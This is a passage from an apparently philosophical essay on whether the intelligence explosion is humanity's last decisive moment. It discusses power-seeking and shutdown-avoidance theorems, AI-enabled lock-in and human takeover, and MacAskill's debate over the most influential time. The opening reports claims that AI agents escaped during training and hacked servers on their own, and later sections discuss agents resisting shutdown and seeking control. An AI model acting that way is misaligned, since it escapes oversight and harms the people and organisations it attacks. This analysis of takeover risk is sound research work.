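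This is a fair reply to Russell's example, but what a system says about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. Kim mentions reports that hundreds of AI agents escaped during the training of OpenAI's model Astra between May and July 2026, and hacked servers and organisations on their own. Such models can explain why hacking is wrong, so if the reports are true, moral understanding may restrain a system less than Thorstad hopes. But breaking into servers is very different from seeking control over humanity, and Thorstad is right that somebody still has to explain how one would lead to the other.

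### The theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove in 2021 that power-seeking is normal. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves between states, each of which gives it some reward. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step relative to this one. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent in a powerful state can therefore expect to do well on average across the goals it might have.

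Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more power for most ways of assigning rewards. For example, a very patient agent might choose between shutting down for good and entering a room with two states, where it can settle in whichever has the higher reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them, and entering the room is best in four. If the room had 99 states, shutting down would be best in only one case out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents tend to avoid being shut down. They conjectured that very patient agents would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

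Thorstad's first of three objections is that a machine can resist being shut down without trying to disempower humanity. In this model, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that a machine that prefers to keep its options open might have a reason to keep people around, because without them it would have fewer agents to interact with.

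He also thinks the counting argument proves too much. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a thousand connected states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and can only do something harmless there, like counting sheep. Dreamland contains the best state in about 91 percent of cases when the alternative is the room with 99 states, so by this argument we could make machines safe just by offering it to them. If that seems absurd, because a clever agent would notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

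Finally, the theorem covers every way of shuffling an agent's values, but training doesn't shuffle them at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he gives these four outcomes, a crime would come out best three times out of four, but that doesn't mean he was ever likely to become a criminal. Similarly, the number of terrible goals a machine could have doesn't show how likely training is to give it one.

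These objections seem to me to defeat the theorem as an argument about real machines.

They do less to undermine the simpler claim that a system with bad goals would find power useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in that claim but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know what it wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A bigger budget that comes with closer supervision is better for some goals and worse for others, but total control is better for almost all of them. The exception matters here because the last-fork argument describes such an agent, a superintelligence without rivals.

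### When people command the machines

The argument does not require machines that seek power, because some people already want power over others. MacAskill and Moorhouse list human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger from AI takeover. Bostrom also warned that the developers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever was paying them.

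Work that makes AI systems more obedient could make a machine takeover less likely. But a dictator who used AI to take over would need systems that obey him, so the same work could make a human takeover more likely unless someone also limits what any one person can order the systems to do. Even if all of Thorstad's criticisms are right, they apply only to a machine takeover.

A would-be dictator still has to get ahead of everyone else. If five companies in three countries have about equally good AI systems, none can simply impose its will. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and want many parties to have access to the best AI systems.

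### How power could last

Tyrannies have always ended, usually because the tyrant died, his successor wanted something different, his officials stopped obeying him, or a foreign army arrived. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all human mental work, would make it possible to remove each of these causes. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. MacAskill makes a related case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

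Goals stored on a computer could be preserved more exactly than those in a religion or a constitution, which change as people copy, translate and argue about them. A computer can keep three copies of a file, compare them regularly, and use the two that match to correct one that differs. If each copy has a one in a million chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, the chance that two copies are wrong there is only about three in a trillion.

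An exact text isn't enough, because new situations raise questions that its writers never considered. American judges have the exact words of their constitution and still disagree about what they mean. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing minds as well as words. An institution could keep a copy of the AI system that first understood the goals, or a detailed simulation of a founder's brain, and run it again whenever a hard question came up, as if judges could consult James Madison. Each run would end before the mind had time to change its views.

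An AI system also doesn't age, so it needs no successor. A human ruler wouldn't need one either if medicine ended ageing, and MacAskill points out that the death of a dictator has often been the best chance of change. The ruler also wouldn't depend on other people to carry out orders if machines could do it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and tax collectors can stop working, but an army of machines copied from one loyal original might never disobey.

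The remaining threat is foreign armies. If one group controlled the whole Earth, an attack could come only from space, and the group might reach space before any rival did. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. In that case, whoever claimed them early could keep them indefinitely, and a few decades of competition might permanently fix how the galaxy is divided.

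A machine might also protect its own goals without being told to. Bostrom argues that if you want X above all, you won't turn yourself into someone who wants Y, because X would then be less likely to happen. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Gandhi, who doesn't want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. Bostrom admits that the reasoning may not apply to humans, whose drives compete and change and who may have no top goal. He saw this as a reason to build a superintelligence with one clearly stated top goal. But today's language models get their habits from training, not from a top goal that someone wrote into them, and may be more like humans in this respect than like the machine he had in mind.

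### Drift, rivalry and error

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lasting control would be technically possible. It is harder to say whether anyone would achieve it, because small risks add up over long periods. If an institution had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down each century, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. To have an even chance, it would have to cut the risk to about 1 in 14,000 per century.

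Value drift is one way it might break down. A system that never changed would be safe from drift, but it would stop learning, and sooner or later would face something it couldn't handle. One that improved itself, or built better successors, would have to make sure each new version shared its goals. This is the alignment problem again, with the machine in the position humans are in now. It would probably be much better at solving the problem than we are, but it would have to solve it many times.

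Competition between powerful systems makes this worse, because one that refuses to change may lose to others that will do anything to win. Over time, the survivors might have goals that none of their makers chose. But the rivals might foresee this and agree to divide the universe and enforce the agreement together. Such a treaty would lock in a compromise instead of one side's values, and could last just as long.

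Perfect copying preserves the original's mistakes. If a founder had a false belief about biology, every copy would share it, and comparing the copies would not reveal the error. An army of identical soldiers has the same weakness, since whatever fools one will fool them all. An institution could guard against this by using varied systems that check one another, but the more they vary, the more likely some are to disagree about its goals.

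So a lock-in lasting a million years seems possible but far from certain, even for a group that has already won. One lasting a few centuries seems much more plausible. That would be a catastrophe for many generations, but people might still have large decisions to make afterwards.

### Would it be the last?

The intelligence explosion could be the last fork in two senses. It would be the last fork of any kind if only one lasting future remained possible afterwards, which requires the winner's goals to persist as well as its power. It would be the last fork *humans control* if there were later forks but machines decided them. This could happen even if the winner fell, as long as humans never regained power. Drift and rivalry are good objections to the claim that there would be no more forks, but they do little to show that humans would regain control. If an empire of machines collapsed after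 ten thousand years, other machines would most likely replace it.

The explosion might instead be the first of several forks close together, as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe. They argue that it would bring many decisions that are hard to reverse, and that alignment is only one of them. Others concern new weapons, the concentration of power, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and AI's effect on people's ability to find out what is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse are replying to the many people who expect superintelligence and think that everything depends on alignment, because humanity would lose power for good if it failed and superintelligence would solve all the other problems if it succeeded.

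To show what this might be like, they imagine the discoveries of the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within twenty-four hours would have led to a much riskier course. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be much as if technology had advanced at its usual speed while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

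Superintelligent advisers could help with much of this, so MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems can wait for them. A problem can't wait if it arrives before the advisers do. For example, an AI system that is good at biology but well short of superintelligence might help someone make a new pathogen, which could harm people before the advisers exist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why some problems that arrive later have to be dealt with early. Early decisions set precedents, as the first laws on digital minds or on property in space might. Some measures take a long time to work, and slow institutions can't reform themselves in a month. And people agree more readily to share power before they know who will have it. Two countries that each have an even chance of winning the race to superintelligence might both sign a treaty to divide the benefits, but once one has won, it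 has much less reason to sign.

Other questions can probably wait. For example, people can decide later how to spend an enormous increase in wealth, as long as nobody has taken it all in the meantime. They could also put off more problems by getting superintelligent help sooner, improving it, or giving more people access to it. Wider access matters a good deal, because an AI adviser loyal to one company's chief executive won't be much help to anyone who wants to limit that executive's power.

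The order in which inventions arrive could also change the number of forks. In 2003, Bostrom worried about nanotechnology weapons. If they came first, humanity would have to survive them and then survive superintelligence. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could deal with the weapons. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. But that advice assumes that haste won't make superintelligence much more dangerous. Vinge's point about competition suggests that it would, because developers in a hurry leave out the safety rules that slow them down.

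Success with alignment doesn't have to end human control either. Bostrom suggests that people who don't know what to aim for could ask a superintelligence to work out what they would want if they were cleverer and had thought about it for a very long time. Whether asking would be their last decision depends on what they could do with the answer. If they can reject it, ask again or switch to another adviser, they are still in charge. But if they have told the superintelligence to carry out the answer whatever they say later, they have given up control, even if everything it does is good for them.

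## The view that more influential times probably lie ahead

In 2019 and 2022, MacAskill argued that the most influential people probably live in the future, and that altruists who care equally about all times should mostly save their resources or use them to recruit successors. People who believe in a time of perils or a coming lock-in usually conclude instead that anyone who cares about the long-run future should act now.

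He had two reasons. First, before anyone looks at the evidence, the chance of being among the most influential people in a vast future is tiny, as the next section discusses. Second, influence has grown with knowledge and will probably keep growing.

### What influentialness measures

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill defined one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living in the first than in the second, given that the altruist has to spend it on direct work. Because money is hard to compare across centuries, he suggested using a megajoule of stored energy as the unit, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

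The measure depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it, so a man who could have talked Hitler out of politics counts as influential. It also depends on what people know at the time, so a hunter-gatherer whose actions could determine the future isn't influential if he doesn't know it. Future people could therefore be more influential than we are even if their opportunities are worse, as long as they understand those opportunities much better.

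We have to judge how influential people will be in 2300 using the probabilities we now assign to what they will know and how well they will choose. We decide in a similar way whether a medical test is worth paying for before we know its result.

Finally, only direct spending counts. Otherwise earlier people would almost always count as more influential, because they could invest their money and leave a larger sum to whichever later generation could use it best. MacAskill's claim that people in 1600 were less influential than we are is therefore consistent with a fund started then doing enormous good today.

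MacAskill takes the idea of influentialness from a model of philanthropy by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, the good that someone does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less effective, and a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. Influentialness is that scale factor. MacAskill adds that it depends on the person as well as the time. Even if the present offers great opportunities to protect the long-run future, a farmer in the Central African Republic has no way to take them.

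### The case for waiting

The case starts from the compound growth described earlier. At 5 percent a year, one point above world growth, a fund becomes about 17,000 times as large over two centuries, and its share of the world economy becomes about seven times as large. The fund can then buy far more of anything whose price has stayed the same. But the increase in its share is often what matters, because influence over laws or the use of a new technology depends partly on what other people can spend, and they will be richer too.

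Extra money also tends to achieve less once the easiest work is done. Suppose, for illustration, that the good a fund does rises with the square root of its size. A fund that grew 17,000-fold would then do about 130 times as much good, and one that grew sevenfold would do about 2.7 times as much. Even with sevenfold growth, the present would have to be about 2.7 times as influential as 2226 to justify spending the fund now.

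Waiting can be worthwhile even if the fund doesn't grow, because a successor may be wiser. MacAskill imagines that you have a 60 percent chance of finding the right use for a unit of resources, and a future person has an 80 percent chance. The right use does one unit of good and a wrong use does none. You would do 0.6 units of good in expectation and she would do 0.8, so you should pass the resources on, even if doing so sacrifices up to 0.2 units of good.

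She may also have different options. If your best option is worth 1 and hers is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5, hers is worth 1.25 on average, and again you should pass the resources on. If hers has only a 10 percent chance of being worth 2, it is worth 0.65 on average, and you should spend the resources yourself. MacAskill admits that treating future people as machines for turning resources into good outcomes is "somewhat cold-hearted", but it makes the comparison easy to see.

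All of these figures assume that the resources reach the successor and that she still has a choice to make. In the 60 and 80 percent example, spending now is better if the chance that either assumption fails is more than one in four. Long investments are especially vulnerable. A 1 percent chance each year that thieves, governments or unfaithful trustees take the whole fund would cancel the expected sevenfold gain in its share of the world economy.

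Extinction or lock-in could also happen before a more influential time arrives. MacAskill accepts this, but in Trammell's model this risk affects how heavily an altruist should discount the future, not how influential each time is. So even if some later time would be more influential than the present by this measure, it could still be right to spend now, because that later time may never come.

He thinks people should eventually stop waiting. Learning will slow down, and may have been slowing for fifty years already. Each generation of delay also leaves a little less future to improve, so at some point the loss from another century of saving will outweigh the gain.

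MacAskill argues that even if the present is enormously influential, altruists should save their money for a more influential time if a fund can last until then. He concedes that times a million years away hardly matter to this decision if no fund can last that long. But he thinks it is also unlikely that we are the most influential of all the people who will live in the next thousand years.

### What people have learned since 1600

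The inductive argument is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Since knowledge should keep growing, later people should be more influential than we are.

MacAskill argues that a well-educated European in 1600 was poorly placed to improve the long-run future. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He didn't know that an asteroid or a supervolcano could end civilisation, and couldn't have prevented it if he had. MacAskill thinks his moral beliefs were an even greater handicap. Most people then thought slavery was natural and approved of torturing heretics, so a generous man might have left his fortune to the Inquisition, when it would have been better to pass the money on to us.

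There may be one exception, which is that people in 1600 could shape values that lasted for centuries, especially through religious institutions.

The comparison is closer for 1920 or 1970, when people could already know that new technology might threaten humanity's survival. But scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and it took them from the 1970s to the 1990s to agree that people were changing the climate. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. Without that field, MacAskill doubts that many altruists would have reliably put preventing extinction first.

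He also checks whether the trend holds for people who only want to help their contemporaries. In the 1920s, cheap lifesaving medicines for the poorest people didn't exist, so a gift would not necessarily have gone further then, even though the world was much poorer. By the 1970s such medicines were available, and eradicating smallpox was very cost-effective. However, so many other aid projects failed that donors could not have reliably picked out the successes in advance.

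Nobody yet knows how large a disaster civilisation could recover from, how to forecast reliably more than a few years ahead, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The answer to any of these questions could change what altruists should do. MacAskill also argues against Parfit from Parfit's own hope that ethics without religion, which he thought had barely begun, might make great progress. If it does, our descendants should be much better than we are at spending money well.

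This part of the argument depends on whether changes in values are improvements. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill considers the Victorians, who might have preferred promoting their own values badly to having us promote ours well. If morality is only a matter of what each person values, they had no reason to leave us their money, though they could have put it in a foundation bound to Victorian values. MacAskill leans towards the view that there are moral truths to discover, in which case later people may know more of them. But even the Victorian foundation's trustees would benefit from better science, so rejecting moral progress doesn't defeat the whole argument.

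### Later hinges

MacAskill took seriously some reasons to think that the present is unusual. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year, and this can't last. Even at 2 percent a year, after 10,000 years the economy would have to produce 10 million trillion times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief by the standards of a long history. If a few inventions decide the future, people are more likely to come across them during a period of rapid invention.

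Humanity is also small compared with what it could become. A given sum is a larger share of humanity's resources now than it would be if humanity spanned many star systems. A message can now reach almost everyone at once, but would take four years to reach even the nearest star.

However, these reasons apply to the next several centuries about as well as to this one. People may stay on Earth for thousands of years, and would still be easy to reach after settling the rest of the solar system, since light crosses the asteroid belt in an hour. Fast change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which may leave longtermists with less influence than in a slower age. MacAskill concluded that the most influential people may well live in the next few thousand years, but saw no strong reason to think they are alive now. In 2019 he put the chance that this is the most influential century between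 0.1 and 1 percent, and called the figures "very made-up and very unstable".

His 2019 post suggests some later times that might matter more. A final world war could leave a single global culture, one religion could replace all the others, or a world government could adopt a constitution that lasts indefinitely.

The settlement of other star systems could be a particularly good opportunity for patient altruists. If governments and companies auctioned the systems and the returns took thousands of years to arrive, most bidders wouldn't pay much, and longtermists could buy enormous influence cheaply. MacAskill mentions Alaska, which cost the United States about $120 million in today's money and now has an economy of $54 billion a year. But whether such an auction is a reason to wait depends on how far in the future it is, and on whether anyone will hold one instead of taking the systems they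 can reach.

### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen points out that if influence has been rising all along, the present is the most influential time so far. Someone who reasons as if he were a random member of humanity should find this very unlikely, just as MacAskill does the hinge claim. The argument can survive this objection, because if influence rises steadily, every generation is the most influential up to its time, so it isn't surprising that ours is.

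But Mogensen also notes that MacAskill gives little evidence of a steady rise. MacAskill compares 1600, 1920 and 1970 with the present, but hardly with one another. All three comparisons would give the same results if influence had stayed flat for most of history and then jumped in the last few decades. A single jump is a poor basis for predicting further rises, and might even be evidence that the present is special.

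To repair the argument, MacAskill would have to compare the earlier dates with one another. This seems possible for the last few centuries. Someone in 1970 could have read Good's warning about intelligent machines or worked to prevent nuclear war, while someone in 1600 had no comparable way to reduce the risk of extinction. It is much less clear that people in 1600 were more influential than people in the year 1, when an altruist could have helped shape a new world religion.

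Mogensen's next objection is about whose beliefs determine how influential people are. MacAskill says he is using our probabilities, but he also says that people in 1600 were less influential because they knew so little. By our probabilities, some of the actions open to them might have done enormous good, even if they didn't know it. Their moral errors raise the same problem. If influence depends on what people *could* do, a man who would have given his fortune to the Inquisition is no less influential for that error, because he could have given the money to a better cause.

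Mogensen himself suggests a solution, which is to ask what would have happened if people had tried to do the most good through direct spending. We would use their factual and moral beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and our own to judge the results. On this version, the man of 1600 has little influence because even his best efforts would have gone badly. This seems to be what MacAskill meant, and it fully answers the objection.

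The line between spending and investing is harder to draw. Mogensen finds it odd that we could have more influence than the people whose choices shaped our own. MacAskill can claim that we do only because he counts much of their effect on us as investment, and he doesn't explain what that covers. He counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but changing people's values through religious institutions as possibly direct spending. Mogensen asks whether investment also includes money spent on recruiting, or time spent making existing altruists more powerful. It can't include everything that aims at the distant future, because then longtermists would always be investing and would have no choice to make between the two.

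One workable answer is to ask who makes the final choice. Someone who saves money or recruits successors lets later people decide what to do, while someone who prevents a pandemic or gets a law against torture passed has already chosen the result. Founding a university does some of both, but a few mixed cases don't undermine the inductive argument.

Even with a clear line, Mogensen thinks MacAskill compares the wrong things. We have to choose between spending and investing *today*, so we need to know which does more good, and by how much. Suppose the good people could do by investing had always equalled the good they could do by spending, and both had risen over time. Influence would have been rising throughout history, but this would give us no reason to invest rather than spend.

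This objection is sound, but the world it describes would have to be rather strange. The value of investing comes from what later people do with the money that reaches them. If they can do more with each unit, and the fund has grown, investing should do better than spending now unless most of the money is lost or misused along the way. The inductive argument therefore depends on how often funds survive for centuries and keep their purpose, and MacAskill provides no evidence about this. It also assumes that later people will have the power to change things, and his own view has changed most on this point.

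### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in the same year as the chapter. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, reads the book as claiming that no period in history matters more than roughly the coming century. But in the passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill writes that by choosing wisely "we can be pivotal", which could be true even if someone later is more influential.

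By 2025 the change was clear. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill contrasted two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take the outside view assume their own time is ordinary and expect broad trends to continue, while those who take the inside view try to understand what is driving events, even if that leads them to predict a break with those trends. In early 2020, for example, the outside view suggested a fairly normal year, but anyone who took the exponential growth of Covid seriously could see that the world was about to change.

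MacAskill said he had been informally comparing the inside and outside views since he wrote his sceptical post. He thought that people he knew who used the inside view had done better at predicting the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. Some had bet their own money and earned far higher returns than the market.

This is weak evidence. He kept no formal record, which he regrets, and it is easy to remember the friends who were right. In the 2022 chapter he had warned that confirmation bias and the vividness of current events make people overrate their own time. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, mostly don't share his new views. Correctly predicting a pandemic a few months ahead also doesn't show that someone can judge what will matter in a million years.

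His other reason was that the evidence about AI itself had become much better. Models were doing fairly well on tests of AI research, and investment was growing at a rate that could not last long. A later section discusses how strong this evidence is.

MacAskill has also come to think that some of the later hinges may come fairly soon. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to let people have lasting effects on the long-run future. The developments he lists in his summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (from Forethought, the research organisation where he now works), include AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and the ability to design new beings or permanently alter oneself. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*,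 he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years above one in three. He says that many of these developments could then follow in quick succession, though he isn't very confident that they will happen.

This weakens the case for waiting without refuting the inductive argument. MacAskill explained his change of mind by citing prior probability and stable trends, and didn't deny that later people will know more. But their knowledge won't help if somebody has already settled the matter. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an intelligence explosion has a one in three chance of happening within ten years and would leave a successor nothing to decide. Her 80 percent chance of doing the right thing falls to about 53 percent, worse than your 60. Growth wouldn't quite make up the difference, because the fund's share of the world economy would rise by only about a tenth in ten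 years.

MacAskill still thinks we know too little to choose humanity's final destination. Wiblin, who interviewed him again in February 2026, summarises his view that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them. MacAskill wants people to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future without deciding in advance what that future is. He compares this to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which settled how people would make decisions and left many of those decisions to them.

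So he still wants to leave important choices to wiser successors, but now he mainly wants to make sure they will have those choices. The essays in *Better Futures* (2025) list preventing autocracy and making some commitments explicitly temporary among the ways to keep options open. The successors may also arrive much sooner than he used to expect, since they could be today's decision-makers a few years from now, with better AI advisers.

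Even if more influential times lie ahead, some choices have to be made now. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill said that the character companies give their AI systems now may set precedents for the character of superintelligence. He doesn't conclude that people should concentrate on the earliest dates at which it could arrive. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which he wrote with Mia Taylor and Forethought published in January 2026, argues that focusing on those dates isn't obviously the way to have more impact. He also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, because he expects it to go too fast for people to think their decisions through.

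## How unlikely the claim is before looking at the evidence

MacAskill's inductive argument relies on facts about 1600 and 1970, but his other argument requires only a guess at how many people will ever live. On that argument, the claim that we are among the most influential people ever looks extremely unlikely before we consider AI or nuclear weapons. The probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence is called a prior, and most of the dispute is about which prior to use.

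### A random member of humanity

The argument rests on what Bostrom named the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers of your kind who ever exist. Mogensen illustrates it with a party. If you are one of 20 guests and know only that the host secretly admires four of them, you should be 20 percent confident that you are one of the four. Only one guest can be the one the host admires most, so your chance of being that guest is 5 percent. In general, if *m* of the *n* people in a group have some property, your prior chance of having it is *m/n*.

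MacAskill applies the rule to influence. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even with only a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If our descendants also settled a thousandth of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars in similar numbers, there would be a trillion trillion future people. Your chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. The chance is tiny even if far fewer people are to come. With only a hundred trillion, it is one in a hundred million, which is like winning a lottery.

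### When nobody knows how many people will live

These figures assume a vast future, but Parfit thought our time matters because humanity may not have one. Mogensen shows that using the expected number of people to account for this possibility gives the wrong answer.

Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, counted in millions. If N is *n*, your chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1/*n*. To get your overall chance, you average these chances, weighting each by the probability of that population:

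Pr(among the million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N).

That is the expected value of 1/N. It can be far larger than 1/E(N), which is one divided by the expected population.

Suppose the host tossed a coin to decide whether to invite 10 guests or 1,000. Your chance of being the favourite would be 1 in 10 at the small party and 1 in 1,000 at the large one. Your overall chance would be just over 5 percent, nearly all of it from the small party. That is much higher than the 1 in 505 you would get by using the expected number of guests.

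Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people in Mogensen's example are the last generation. If they are, a million people are 1 in 7,700 of everyone who remains. The prior is therefore at least a tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000, however small the chance would be if more generations follow. This is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

The correction still holds under a second rule that MacAskill also accepts, the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that many people exist. Under this rule, you would think the large party a hundred times as likely as the small one, and your chance of being the favourite would fall to 1 in 505. But suppose you also know that you were the seventh guest to arrive. A random guest is a hundred times as likely to be seventh at a party of ten as at a party of a thousand, so the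 two adjustments cancel and your chance returns to 5 percent. The same reasoning applies to human history because we know roughly where we come in the order of births.

It keeps the prior for Parfit's claim from being tiny, since that claim leaves open whether humanity survives. Someone can think that extinction is fairly likely and that the expected future is enormous, and still give a reasonable prior to our being among the most influential people left. But it doesn't do the same for the claim that we are decisive *and* a vast future follows. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 chance comes from the case in which nobody follows us. If a trillion trillion people do follow, our chance is still one in a million trillion. In March 2020, MacAskill added a note to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* saying that he had meant to discuss this joint claim.

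Under this prior, the vastness of the future doesn't make a tiny chance of deciding it worth acting on, because a larger future raises the stakes and lowers your chance of deciding it by the same factor. If a million people together settle the fate of a trillion trillion, each settles the fate of a million trillion on average. But your chance of being one of those million people is one in a million trillion, so you should expect to settle the fate of one person.

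Counting the people who lived before us strengthens the case against the claim less than one might expect. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential people in history is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that anyone deciding whether to save money needs to compare us only with the future people who might receive it. MacAskill himself believes that we are more influential than everyone before us, so he can hardly object that this is too improbable to believe.

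### Moving a small prior

Strong enough evidence can make a claim probable even if its prior probability is low. To update, you multiply the prior odds of the claim by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In 2019, MacAskill used a prior of 1 in 100,000 that this is the most influential century. He supposed that civilisation had a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, which gives about a million expected centuries, and then restricted the search to the first tenth of them. (This divides by an expected length, which is the mistake Mogensen describes, but the figure still works as an example.)

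He then reasoned that if we lived at the hinge of history, we would almost certainly have arguments that seemed to show it. If we didn't, we might have such arguments anyway, and he put the chance of that at 1 in 100. That is about the rate if only one century in the past 10,000 years had seemed decisive, on apparently strong evidence, to the people living in it. Having these arguments is therefore about 100 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false (a Bayes factor of 100), which raises the claim's probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. To raise it to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times likelier if the claim were true.

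MacAskill compared this with medical evidence. Under certain assumptions, a randomised trial that just passes the usual test of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". He couldn't see why informal arguments about the distant future should count thousands of times as much as a good trial.

The factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the task is easier than the comparison makes it sound. Nine such trials would give a factor of nearly 20,000. But arguments about the future are rarely independent. Several arguments for an imminent lock-in may all depend on the assumption that AI will soon take over AI research, and if that is false, they all fail.

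### Why the conclusion is fishy

We readily accept some very improbable things. When you deal out a shuffled pack of cards, the chance of getting that exact order is about 1 in 10^68, yet you don't doubt what you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but an unshuffled pack is quite likely to produce it, and unshuffled packs are not very rare.

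MacAskill calls it fishy to conclude that we live at the most influential time ever. Poor reasoning often makes people's own time look important, so it may be a better explanation for that conclusion than the truth of the claim. There would be no such reason to suspect the conclusion that we live in the 1,047th most influential century.

This worry limits how strongly a convincing argument can support the claim. Suppose that one ordinary period in a hundred produces an equally convincing argument that it is the decisive one. Then we are at most 100 times likelier to have such an argument if our period is decisive than if it is ordinary, however flawless the argument looks. For a factor of 10,000, at most one ordinary period in 10,000 could produce such an argument.

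Lottery winners can meet that standard. The odds against them are enormous, but a losing ticket almost never matches the published numbers. Nobody has such a reliable check on arguments about the next million years. One could still raise the limit by showing that an argument avoids the faults of earlier false alarms. How far depends on how often people have misjudged their own times, and why.

A stranger explanation is that we live in a computer simulation. Historians study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants might likewise simulate the most influential time in history more often than any other. People who seem to live at that time would then be unusually likely to be simulated, and their efforts to protect the long-run future might achieve very little. MacAskill mentions this possibility but prefers the more ordinary explanation that the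 arguments are not very strong. One commenter on his post replied that the possibility of simulation needn't change what we should do, because if people who really live at the most influential time can affect enough lives, most of the expected value of our choices still comes from the chance that we are those people.

### The surprise of being early

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that the claim seems unlikely mostly because of how early we are, not how influential we are. If a trillion trillion people are to come, a random person has only about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first 100 billion. But anyone who believes in such a future must already accept that we are among those first 100 billion. Roughly a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive today. So if some early century is the decisive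 one, the chance of living in it is only about ten times smaller than the chance of being this early.

Shlegeris thinks someone who didn't know they lived in early times could still expect those times to be decisive. His reasons are the same as those for the time of perils view, such as that a civilisation spread among the stars would be safer.

If our position still seems too surprising, he says, we should mainly doubt that we are early, since the future may be short, or we may be in a simulation or badly confused. A short future is the conclusion of the Doomsday argument, which treats our early place in the order of births as evidence that few people will follow. MacAskill avoids this conclusion with the self-indication assumption, which gives extra weight to large populations and so cancels the evidence from our birth order.

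MacAskill therefore has to say how influential early people are. He accepts that they are more likely to be influential than later people, but says that coming first makes little difference by itself, since the first person ever to live has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person. It matters more whether early civilisations are unusually fragile or easy to steer, and we can't learn that from the Self-Sampling Assumption.

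Shlegeris also turns the argument against patient philanthropy. If money can grow for thousands of years, people who live early in history, including us, can do far more good by investing than almost anyone born later, which would also make us exceptional. MacAskill doesn't contradict himself, because his measure leaves out investment, but a general suspicion of exceptional opportunities gives little support to waiting for later ones.

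### Ord's prior

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord proposed a prior that favours early centuries for when a pivotal event, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in, would first happen. An early event would rule out a later one, so each century is less likely than the one before to be when it happens.

He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose every century has the same unknown chance *h* of such an event, and that *h* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of *n* quiet centuries is the average of (1 − h)^n, which is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of one more than that is 1/(n + 2). After *n* quiet centuries, the next one is therefore quiet with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that it brings the event is

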